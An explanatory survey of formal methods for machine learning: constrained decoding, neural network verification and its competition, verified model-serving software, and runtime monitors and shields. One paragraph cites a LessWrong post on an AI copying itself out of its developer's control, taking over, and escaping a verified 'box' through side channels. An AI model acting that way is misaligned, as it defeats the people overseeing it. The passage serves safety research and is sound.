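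In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two causes separately. Across six models with publicly available weights, asking for a format reduced accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking reduced it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models, including Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Haiku did much worse in Fan's study, possibly because of the more elaborate schema and the token limit. Another of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, had severe problems with masking in formats other than JSON. Its maths accuracy was 59 percentage points lower with enforced XML than with free text.

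Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking itself is harmless. They tested eleven open models and found that with the same prompt and the same expected format, masking matched or improved accuracy. They also give a proof. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning, and the correct answer Y consists of T tokens and satisfies the constraint. Then the probability of Y with masking is

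q(Y) = p(Y)/(Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where p(Y) is its probability without masking and each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. No Z is greater than 1, so q(Y) can't be smaller than p(Y).

This is compatible with the distortion in the A and B example. If B is correct, the model produces it 10% of the time with or without masking. But if users retry until the output is valid, they get B 92% of the time. Masking is never worse than accepting whatever the model writes, but it can be much worse than retrying.

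The results also depend on how researchers score answers. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in a broken format as wrong. Lee and colleagues try to extract the answer anyway, so their unmasked models get credit for some answers that a program expecting JSON couldn't read. This may be one reason Lee and colleagues found that masking lowered scores and Nguyen and colleagues didn't.

Masking helped most when the constraint contained information about the answer. When models had to join the last letters of several names, a mask that allowed only answers of the right length raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Constraints on the reasoning had mixed results. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but reduced one model's accuracy on AIME problems by 6.6%.

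The studies largely agree that the remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the format only to the final answer. In Fan's experiments, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss. When Fan instead forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, it usually wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. With free reasoning, the formal guarantee covers only the final answer, but that is usually the only part another program has to read.

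### Rules about types and meaning

A grammar can ensure that a program has matching brackets, but it can't prevent the program from adding a number to a list. *Type-constrained decoding* also blocks tokens that would make a type error unavoidable. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applied this method to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The method more than halved compilation errors across a range of models and increased the number of programs that worked correctly.

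The difficulty is that the engine has to judge an unfinished program. Suppose `name` is a piece of text and the model has written:

```
let size: number = name.toUpperCase()
```

`toUpperCase` returns text, so this line would break the rule that `size` must be a number if it ended there. But the model could still add `.length`, which gives the number of characters. The engine must therefore allow `toUpperCase()` but stop the model from ending the line right after it. To do this, it has to search for a series of operations that leads from the current type to the required one.

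Other rules make it much harder to tell whether a valid ending exists. For example, a model might write a seating plan for three tables one guest at a time, with a list of pairs who can't sit together. An engine could block any table that would create a forbidden pair. But if Ann, Ben and Cat are at different tables and Dan can't sit with any of them, the engine has to block every table, and the output can't continue. To avoid such dead ends, the engine would have to determine at each step whether the remaining guests can still be seated, which is as hard as finding a valid seating plan in the first place. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that unless the engine can go back and change earlier choices, simple masking assumes at least one valid token is always left.

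Masking is poorly suited to enforcing rules about what a program does. Almost any unfinished program can still become a correct sorting function, because later code can undo whatever came before. For example, a function that starts by reversing its list can go on to sort it. A mask would therefore block hardly anything until the last few lines, and by Rice's theorem no engine could always decide correctly whether the program may end there. It makes more sense to use masking for syntax and types, then require a proof that the finished program follows the rules.

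Complicated rules also take longer to check, so testing every token in the vocabulary may be impractical. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a method that draws a token and checks only that one. If the token is invalid, the method excludes it and draws again. This gives each token the same probability as masking would, usually with far fewer checks.

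### Projecting numbers onto a permitted set

Many neural networks produce numbers instead of text. Designers can guarantee that these numbers satisfy a rule by adding a final *projection layer*, which replaces a prediction with the nearest permitted one. If y is the network's prediction and C is the set of permitted outputs, the layer returns

P(y) = the point z in C that minimises ‖z − y‖².

Suppose a network decides how much electricity two power stations should produce, and together they must supply exactly 100 megawatts. The network predicts (70, 40), which adds up to 110. For a rule of this kind, the nearest permitted point comes from dividing the excess equally, so the layer subtracts 5 from each number and returns (65, 35). More generally, if the rule is a set of independent linear equations Az = b, the formula is

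P(y) = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b).

Here A is the row (1, 1) and b is 100, so AAᵀ is 2, Ay − b is 10, and the correction is 10/2 = 5 for each station.

If neither station can produce more than 60 megawatts, (65, 35) is no longer allowed, and the nearest permitted point is (60, 40). Rules with limits like these have no such simple formula, but standard optimisation software can find the nearest permitted point. Designers can usually train the network with the layer in place, so it learns to make predictions that are good after the correction.

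This works well if C is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside C. There is then exactly one nearest point, and the projection never moves a prediction further from the right answer, provided the right answer is in C. For example, if the best plan is (58, 42), moving from (70, 40) to (60, 40) reduces the error from about 12 to about 3.

Many practical rules aren't convex. For example, a power station may have to be either off or producing at least 20 megawatts, so a prediction of 10 is equally close to two permitted values, 0 and 20. With many such stations, finding the nearest permitted plan can take far too long.

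The guarantee holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data, as long as a permitted output exists and the software finds it. Rounding errors can cause small violations, so designers may need to leave a small safety margin. Like masking, this method doesn't ensure that the output is good. For example, the plan (50, 50) satisfies both rules even if the second station costs ten times as much to run as the first.

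### Penalties during training

Designers can instead penalise a network during training whenever it breaks a rule. DL2, short for "deep learning with differentiable logic", turns a logical rule into a number that is zero if the rule holds and positive if it doesn't. For example, "a is at most b" becomes max(a − b, 0), and "and" becomes addition. For the prediction (70, 40), the total is 10 too high and the first station is 10 over its limit, so the penalty is 20. Designers then train the network to reduce both this penalty and the ordinary prediction error.

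*Semantic loss* does something similar for networks that output probabilities. Suppose a network must give an image exactly one of two labels and assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. If we draw each label independently, the chance of getting exactly one is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The penalty is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30, and it falls to zero as this chance approaches 1.

Such penalties need no extra computation once the network is in use, and they can help it learn a rule when there are few labelled examples. But they don't guarantee that the network will follow the rule. Training may leave small violations in place if that makes predictions more accurate, and even a network that follows the rule on every training example may break it on a new input. Testing can show how often this happens, which gives a statistical guarantee at best. Training can also make a network's properties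 easier to prove, but the formal guarantee then comes from the proof, not the training.

Penalties and projection work well together. Once penalties have trained a network to stay close to the permitted set, the projection layer needs to make only small corrections to remove the remaining violations.

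## Proving properties of a neural network for every input

Neural network verification tries to prove, before a network is used, that it already follows a rule, whereas a projection layer enforces the rule by changing the network's outputs. Given a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For example, X could contain every image made by changing each pixel of a particular stop sign photo by at most a small amount, and Y every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. A verification tool returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y) or no answer.

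### Why testing isn't enough

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, usually from 0 to 255. If each number may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the image has about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions. Nobody can try them all, so testers use algorithms that search for a version the network gets wrong. If one search finds none, a better search may still find one. cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) gives the example of a network that withstands the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to construct misleading inputs, but may fail against methods that need more computation.

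A proof can cover all the versions at once because many networks have a simple structure. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network is a linear function, and standard software can quickly check whether that combination allows a bad output. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

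Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

The proof builds networks that represent logical formulas. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "p or q or not r" can be written as 1 − ReLU(r − p − q). This is 0 if p and q are false and r is true, which is the only case where the condition fails, and 1 otherwise. A network can calculate an expression like this for each condition in a list and add up the results. The property "the output is always less than the number of conditions" then holds exactly if no choice of truth values satisfies them all. The full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1. A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether any such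 list of conditions can be satisfied.

### One small network, three methods

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1. Two separate units each calculate ReLU(x), and the output is the difference:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.25. A person can see that y is always zero because the units are exact copies, but units in a real network rarely are, so tools need a method that doesn't rely on this.

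*Interval arithmetic* keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit. Here, each unit's value is between 0 and 1, so the largest difference these ranges allow is 1 − 0, and the method gives y ≤ 1. This bound is true but too weak to prove the property. The method does not account for both units receiving the same x, so it includes the impossible case where one outputs 1 while the other outputs 0.

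*Linear relaxation* remembers the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

To bound y from above, we use the upper line for the unit with the plus sign and the lower line for the one with the minus sign:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5.

The two x/2 terms cancel. This halves the bound, but it still doesn't prove y ≤ 0.25.

*Splitting* means handling x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. If x ≥ 0, both units output x, so the lines that bound them coincide and y = x − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both units output zero and again y = 0. The two cases cover every x, so y is always zero and the property holds.

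Splitting the input range can also make interval arithmetic work, but it needs more pieces. On the half where x ≥ 0, interval arithmetic still gives y ≤ 1. If we cut that half into four pieces of width 0.25, each unit's value varies by at most 0.25 within a piece, which is just enough for the proof. This takes little computation with one input, but cutting each of an image's 3,072 numbers into four would give 4³⁰⁷² pieces. For images, tools therefore usually split on whether particular units are on or off.

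### Branch and bound

Most leading tools combine bounds and splitting in a method called *branch and bound*:

1. Search briefly for a counterexample, since finding one settles the question.
2. Calculate bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a unit that could be either on or off and split the problem into two branches, one for each state.
4. Calculate new bounds in each branch. Close the branches where the bounds prove the property, and split the others again.

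The tool proves the property once it has closed every branch. If it runs out of time first, it gives no answer. For ReLU networks, the method would always succeed with unlimited time and exact arithmetic, because eventually every unit in a branch has a fixed state, which makes the branch a linear problem. In practice, it works only if good bounds close most branches early.

α,β-CROWN, a tool developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, is named after two ways of improving the bounds. The α stands for the slope of the lower line. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU(x), so in the small example the tool can choose α. The resulting bound on y is the larger of α and 1 − α. With α = 0 it's no better than interval arithmetic, and the best choice is α = ½, which gives the 0.5 above. A large network has many such slopes, and the tool adjusts them together with gradient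 ascent, much as people train a network.

The best slopes can change after a split. Suppose the tool splits only on the state of the unit with the plus sign. In the "on" branch, y is x − ReLU(x), and setting α = 1 gives y ≤ x − x = 0. In the "off" branch, y is −ReLU(x), and setting α = 0 gives y ≤ 0. One split is enough to prove the property.

The β uses the split itself. Suppose the tool is working in a branch where a unit's input z is at most zero, and it has the bound y ≤ z. If it ignores the split and lets z go up to 1, it gets only y ≤ 1. But −z is never negative in this branch, so the tool can add β times −z to the right-hand side, for any β ≥ 0, and the inequality still holds. With β = 1, it gets y ≤ z − z = 0. This calculation is fast, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do it for many branches at once.

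The tool's developers describe further techniques in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). These include extra inequalities, called cutting planes, that tighten the bounds. They also include methods for units other than ReLU, such as those in transformers, the networks behind language models.

Combining bounding methods can also give tighter bounds. Newcomb and Ochoa review 46 studies in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*. One study runs several incomplete tools in parallel and keeps the overlap of their intervals for each unit, which is sound because the unit's true value lies in every interval. Another lets the network's weights, as well as its inputs, vary within known limits, so one proof covers a family of slightly different networks.

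### Aircraft collision avoidance

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the classic test case. Its designers first calculated the system's advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. This was too large for the equipment on many aircraft, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit can be on or off, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

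Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. Their tool, Reluplex, extended the method of an SMT solver with rules for ReLU and split a unit only when it had to. It proved most of the properties it was tried on but found counterexamples to two of them. A single property could take it hours or days. The 2026 competition still uses these networks and properties, in 186 combinations. Tools get six hours for all 186, an average of just under two minutes each.

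ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well. It has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances, angles and speeds. A proof covers every situation in that range, not just those close to one example. However, the proof applies only to a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft stay apart over a series of advisories also depends on how the aircraft move and how their pilots respond.

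### The yearly competition

Researchers have compared verification tools every year since 2020 in the competition VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit that averaged a little over two minutes. The applications include power grids, malware detection and traffic signs. Some of the networks are:

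| Problem set | Task | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Classify images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify images | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

α,β-CROWN came first. This doesn't mean that it solved nearly everything, because the score for each problem set is relative to the best tool's result. If the best tool solves three out of 100 instances, it still gets the full 100 points for that set.

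Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and they call it "vibe-coded". SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that does no splitting, came ninth, ahead of four others, though some of those attempted only some of the problem sets. Its author, at RWTH Aachen University, entered it partly to show which problems are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between good tools.

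Under the rules, a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong one. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. That may deter careless entries, but a system that flies aircraft needs a much lower error rate.

Organisers also can't always tell when a verdict is wrong. They can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they don't check a proof when a tool claims that a property holds. That claim stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues include a set called SoundnessBench, whose networks have hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that wrongly claim a property holds. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. This isn't a proof,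 and its developer describes such verdicts as unsound.

The verification tool is thus part of the trusted base, along with the libraries it uses. ACT, which came tenth, checks for its own mistakes by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the results stay within its calculated bounds. A better solution is for the tool to supply a certificate. In the small example, a certificate would list the branches x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 and, for each, the inequalities whose sum gives y ≤ 0. A short program could check that the branches cover every x and that the sums are right. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such certificates to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. Certificates for large networks can be very long because they have to cover every branch.

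### Why the method doesn't reach language models

The largest network in the table has 138 million parameters, while one of the Llama models in the constrained decoding experiments has 70 billion, about 500 times as many. Llama is also a transformer, and that model is nearly a million times as large as the biggest transformer in the ViT set.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its number of parameters. If a property allows only tiny changes to an input, most units stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so the tool has few to split. A larger set X makes more units uncertain and the bounds looser. Transformers also multiply values that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate ReLU. Errors in the bounds then grow from layer to layer.

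People usually want guarantees about language models for a very large set of inputs, such as every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. These prompts aren't small variations on one example, so a tool has no narrow region to start from. The safeNLP networks avoid this difficulty by taking just 30 numbers per sentence as input, but a proof for a range of those numbers doesn't cover the program that converts a sentence into them.

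No one has a formula for most of the sets Y that people care about, either. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, lists both problems: formal verification has serious trouble with scale, and it often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. So a faster tool alone couldn't prove that a model never gives dangerous advice.

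### Training networks for verification

Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be much harder to verify. The small network above and a network whose weights are all zero both always output zero, but interval arithmetic can prove y ≤ 0.25 only for the second. *Certified training* adjusts a network's weights to make such proofs more likely to succeed.

In the simplest version, the program calculates the network's error on each training image and uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on the error over all permitted changes to the image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that limit, so the network learns to give the right answer and keep its intervals narrow at the same time. But narrow intervals restrict what the network can do, which makes it less accurate on ordinary images.

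Researchers measure success by *certified accuracy*. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool also proves that no permitted change alters the classification. A common test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos showing ten kinds of objects and animals. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, got approximately these results with one of their methods:

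| Permitted change to each colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 80% | 63% |
| Up to 8 | 53% | 35% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of these photos correctly. Even a guarantee against changes that people would barely notice lowers ordinary accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and it covers fewer than two thirds of the photos. The method in the table, from De Palma and colleagues, already reduces this trade-off by training the network on a mixture of two estimates of the worst possible error. Interval arithmetic gives an overestimate, and an attack that searches for bad inputs gives an underestimate.

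The network may also be robust on some of the remaining photos without the tool being able to prove it, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on how often the network withstands every permitted change. In 2026, VNN-COMP added a set of 60 hard instances involving certified training.

Each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one photo, so somebody has to run the tool again for each new photo. Even a successful proof doesn't show that the network's answer is right. *Randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the network's most common answer, works for larger networks but normally gives only a statistical guarantee.

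The permitted changes are also artificial. *Science of Safe AI* points out that in practice, rain, fog or somebody modifying the scene alters the image. Fog can change every pixel by far more than 8 out of 255 and still leave a stop sign recognisable to a driver. To verify a network against fog, engineers would need a mathematical description of how fog changes images, and the proof would apply to real fog only as far as that description was accurate.

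### Proofs based on how a network works

AI may not solve the problem of scale here, even though AI systems now write millions of lines of proof about software. In an account of his career in formal methods and testing, Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is unsure that AI will change much for fully automatic verification. He writes that "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". He acknowledges that language models are good at finding proofs, although that is also intractable in general, and explains that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard search problem.

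The distinction Donaldson draws for software also matters for neural networks. A programmer usually has a reason for believing that a program works, and a proof can spell that reason out. Nobody designed the weights of a trained network, so a verification tool has no such reason to follow and has to split the problem into cases. A short proof would need an explanation of why the network works.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to provide such explanations by working out what the parts of a trained network do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to prove lower limits on the average accuracy of small transformers over all possible inputs.

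Their networks had to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them and counting the mistakes proves its exact accuracy. But each additional number in the list makes this proof 64 times as long.

The explanation is that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by calculating how much smaller numbers could affect the output in the worst case, and checking that the network still outputs the largest number. This lets the proof cover many lists at once. For example, if it only has to consider combinations of three numbers at a time, it has 64³, or about 262,000, to check. Lists for which the worst-case estimate is too pessimistic count as mistakes, so the result is a lower limit on the accuracy.

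Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations led to tighter limits. This gives interpretability researchers a much stricter test of an explanation than stating it in words, because a wrong explanation will not produce a short proof with a good limit.

The main obstacle is noise, the small deviations with no apparent pattern that remain when weights follow the explanation only approximately. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these worst cases add up, even though they would rarely all occur together. Interval arithmetic fails on the small example for much the same reason. In a network with many layers, the total could easily make the limit too loose to be useful.

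Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. For 45% of the networks they trained, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% in a third of the time it takes to try every input. Trying every input is practical on a problem this small, so the proof matters as evidence that the explanation is correct. Earlier explanations of such networks didn't yield a useful lower limit on accuracy.

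Nobody has such a complete explanation of a large language model. An average also has to be taken over a stated set of inputs. For lists of four numbers, that set can be every possible list, but there is no obvious equivalent for the questions people ask a chatbot.

### Rounding errors

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. Suppose part of a network calculates (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. The exact result is x, so the property "if x is between 0 and 5, the output is at most 5" holds. In the common 32-bit format, however, the numbers available near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. For x = 5, the computer rounds 100,000,005 to 100,000,008 and outputs 8, which violates the property.

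The errors in trained networks are usually much smaller, but they matter when an output lies very close to the edge of Y, and attackers can look for such cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) constructed images that a network misclassified even though a tool had proved it would classify them correctly.

Rounding affects the verification tools too. α,β-CROWN calculates in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so its bounds can be slightly wrong. A tool can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the intervals a little wider but keeps them valid. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU, according to its developers. They don't claim this for the GPU, which it uses for larger networks.

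In earlier years, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory verdicts could therefore both be correct. One tool might prove that no input in X leads to a bad output, while another submitted an input just outside X that did.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly in X, and the organisers recalculate its output with a fixed version of standard software. If that output violates the property, any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output is within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't treat it as evidence against a claimed proof. They acknowledge that their reference software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on how a computer runs the network. Anyone who wants a guarantee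 for a real system can prove a stricter bound, such as y ≤ 0.24 when the requirement is y ≤ 0.25, but must also show that rounding can't add more than 0.01.

### The software that runs the model

A great deal of ordinary software also sits between the network and its users. A company that offers a language model runs it on many GPUs, splits the memory between customers, and processes requests from different people together. If this software mixes up two requests, one customer may receive another's answer, even if the network itself is provably correct.

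It is much easier to prove properties of this software than of the network. In June 2026, the research organisation RAND published a study of verified machine learning infrastructure that drew on 23 experts. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs.

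One reason to want formal verification is to protect the AI system and its users from attackers, and the other is to protect everyone else from the AI system. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that hardening power grids and similar systems might make it meaningfully harder for an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control to take over. It also supports using formally verified interfaces as a "box" around an AI, but accepts that an arbitrary superintelligence could probably still get out through side channels.

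Donaldson and his collaborators at Imperial College and the Swiss university EPFL have started Keystone, a project to build verified software for serving language models. The money comes from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which in May 2026 invited proposals for using AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. Teams have to build security-critical components good enough for real use and provide machine-checked proofs of the components' key properties.

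Donaldson considers this kind of software an attractive target because it has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large system. A transformer calculates the next token as a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. A simple program can compute this function slowly, and commercial software speeds it up by storing intermediate results, reusing them for prompts that start the same way, and constantly adding new requests to the group it is processing. Keystone aims to prove that a fast version with such optimisations still computes the same function.

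Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the last digits of the result, and fast software may change that order depending on how many requests it is handling. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one the model writes. To define "same", the specification therefore has to fix the order of the calculations or state how large a difference is acceptable.

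Much of the work concerns GPU kernels, which are functions that thousands of GPU threads run at the same time. A typical bug is a *data race*, in which two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. Donaldson earlier helped develop GPUVerify, a tool for proving that kernels have no data races. Proving that a kernel calculates the right result also requires a precise description of the language the kernel is written in. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company SF-Tensor is writing such a description in Lean for PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language for GPUs.

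If Keystone succeeds, people will have good reason to believe that the software runs a model correctly and keeps each user's data separate. The proof's specification includes the model's weights as given, so if training has made the model prone to writing insecure code, the verified software will reproduce that tendency exactly.

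## Checking actions while a system runs

When nobody can prove in advance that a network will always choose safe actions, designers can add a *monitor*, a small verified program that checks each action just before it happens. The monitor uses a model of what happens next to determine whether the network's proposed action could lead to a violation of the specification. If not, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a safe fallback such as braking takes over.

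The network can be arbitrarily large and opaque, because the proof concerns only the monitor, the fallback and the model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), points out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the main controller.

The main controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

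### Main controller, monitor and backup

The standard version of this design is the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a capable but unverified main controller with a simpler, verified backup controller, and a monitor switches between them.

The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still prevent a violation. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which satisfy the safety rules now, from *recoverable* ones, from which the backup controller can keep satisfying them. The monitor has to keep the system in a recoverable state.

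Suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its main controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. The monitor makes two calculations:

- During that second, the vehicle covers 10 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 11 m and reaches 12 m/s.
- Stopping from 12 m/s then takes 12²/(2 × 5) = 14.4 m.

The monitor allows the acceleration only if at least 25.4 m are free. With 22 m free, it would reject the acceleration but allow the vehicle to keep its speed, since the vehicle would travel 10 m in the next second and need another 10 m to stop. With 15 m free, it would reject both actions, and the backup controller would brake.

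If the vehicle starts out able to stop in time, this prevents a collision no matter what the main controller proposes. Whenever the vehicle can stop in time, every action the monitor allows leaves it able to do so one second later. If the monitor rejects the proposal, the vehicle can still brake.

Now suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². Stopping from 12 m/s takes 24 m, so the manoeuvre needs 35 m. If 30 m are free, the monitor allows it, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s even under full braking. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the wet road allows. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates from it significantly.

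Engineers could have the monitor always assume braking of 3 m/s². The proof would then cover wet roads, though not ice, and the monitor would reject some safe manoeuvres on dry roads. Another option is to check whether observations still fit the model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme, Ammann lists this as an additional layer of defence. But the check may detect weak braking only when the vehicle is already braking hard.

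The monitor also depends on its sensors. If a neural network measures the free distance and misses a pedestrian, the monitor will use the wrong distance in its calculation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to perception, with the learned and safety components working together.

Some machines need a more complex fallback than braking. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane can circle in a safe area and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. If the backup controller is hard to verify, the monitor can check its plans too. For example, it could allow an action only if the backup controller supplies a complete plan for stopping afterwards, and keep that plan in case the next one fails the check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can replace advance verification of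 the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may crash many times before it learns not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a *shield* that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If the shield replaces actions, it has to stay in place after training, because the learner may never have learned to avoid the unsafe ones.

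Their example is a hot-water tank that must never run dry or reach 100 litres. The learner opens and closes a valve, and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second.

A program computes the shield by treating the problem as a game between the controller and the tank. It first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which each available valve setting could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

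For instance, the shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring it to 100. The game has only 602 states because it leaves out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the heater's energy use, which the learner has to find out.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour the model allows could then cause a violation that no later action could prevent. But in the game, any behaviour outside the model is a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing if the tank leaks faster than the model allows.

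When chance plays a large role, ruling out every risk may leave no useful actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that block actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. With limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent committed few violations. An agent without a shield learned to score reasonably well but kept committing violations throughout training. Because small risks can add up, the risk over a whole run can exceed the limit set for each action.

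Those risks are calculated from a model with known probabilities, which people seldom have in practice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that uses samples to estimate a range for each probability and prepares for the worst case within those ranges. It combines a formal guarantee that holds for all probabilities in the ranges with a statistical guarantee that the true probabilities lie within them.

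### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A shield that lists every state works for a small game, but position and speed can take infinitely many values. Engineers therefore describe the safe states with a function. For the vehicle above, let d be the free distance and v the speed, and define

h = d − v²/10.

Since v²/10 is the stopping distance on a dry road, the vehicle can stop in time exactly when h ≥ 0.

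A *barrier function* is a function h that is at least zero in the safe states and negative elsewhere, and that the system can always keep from falling too fast. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that in every state x, some available action must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

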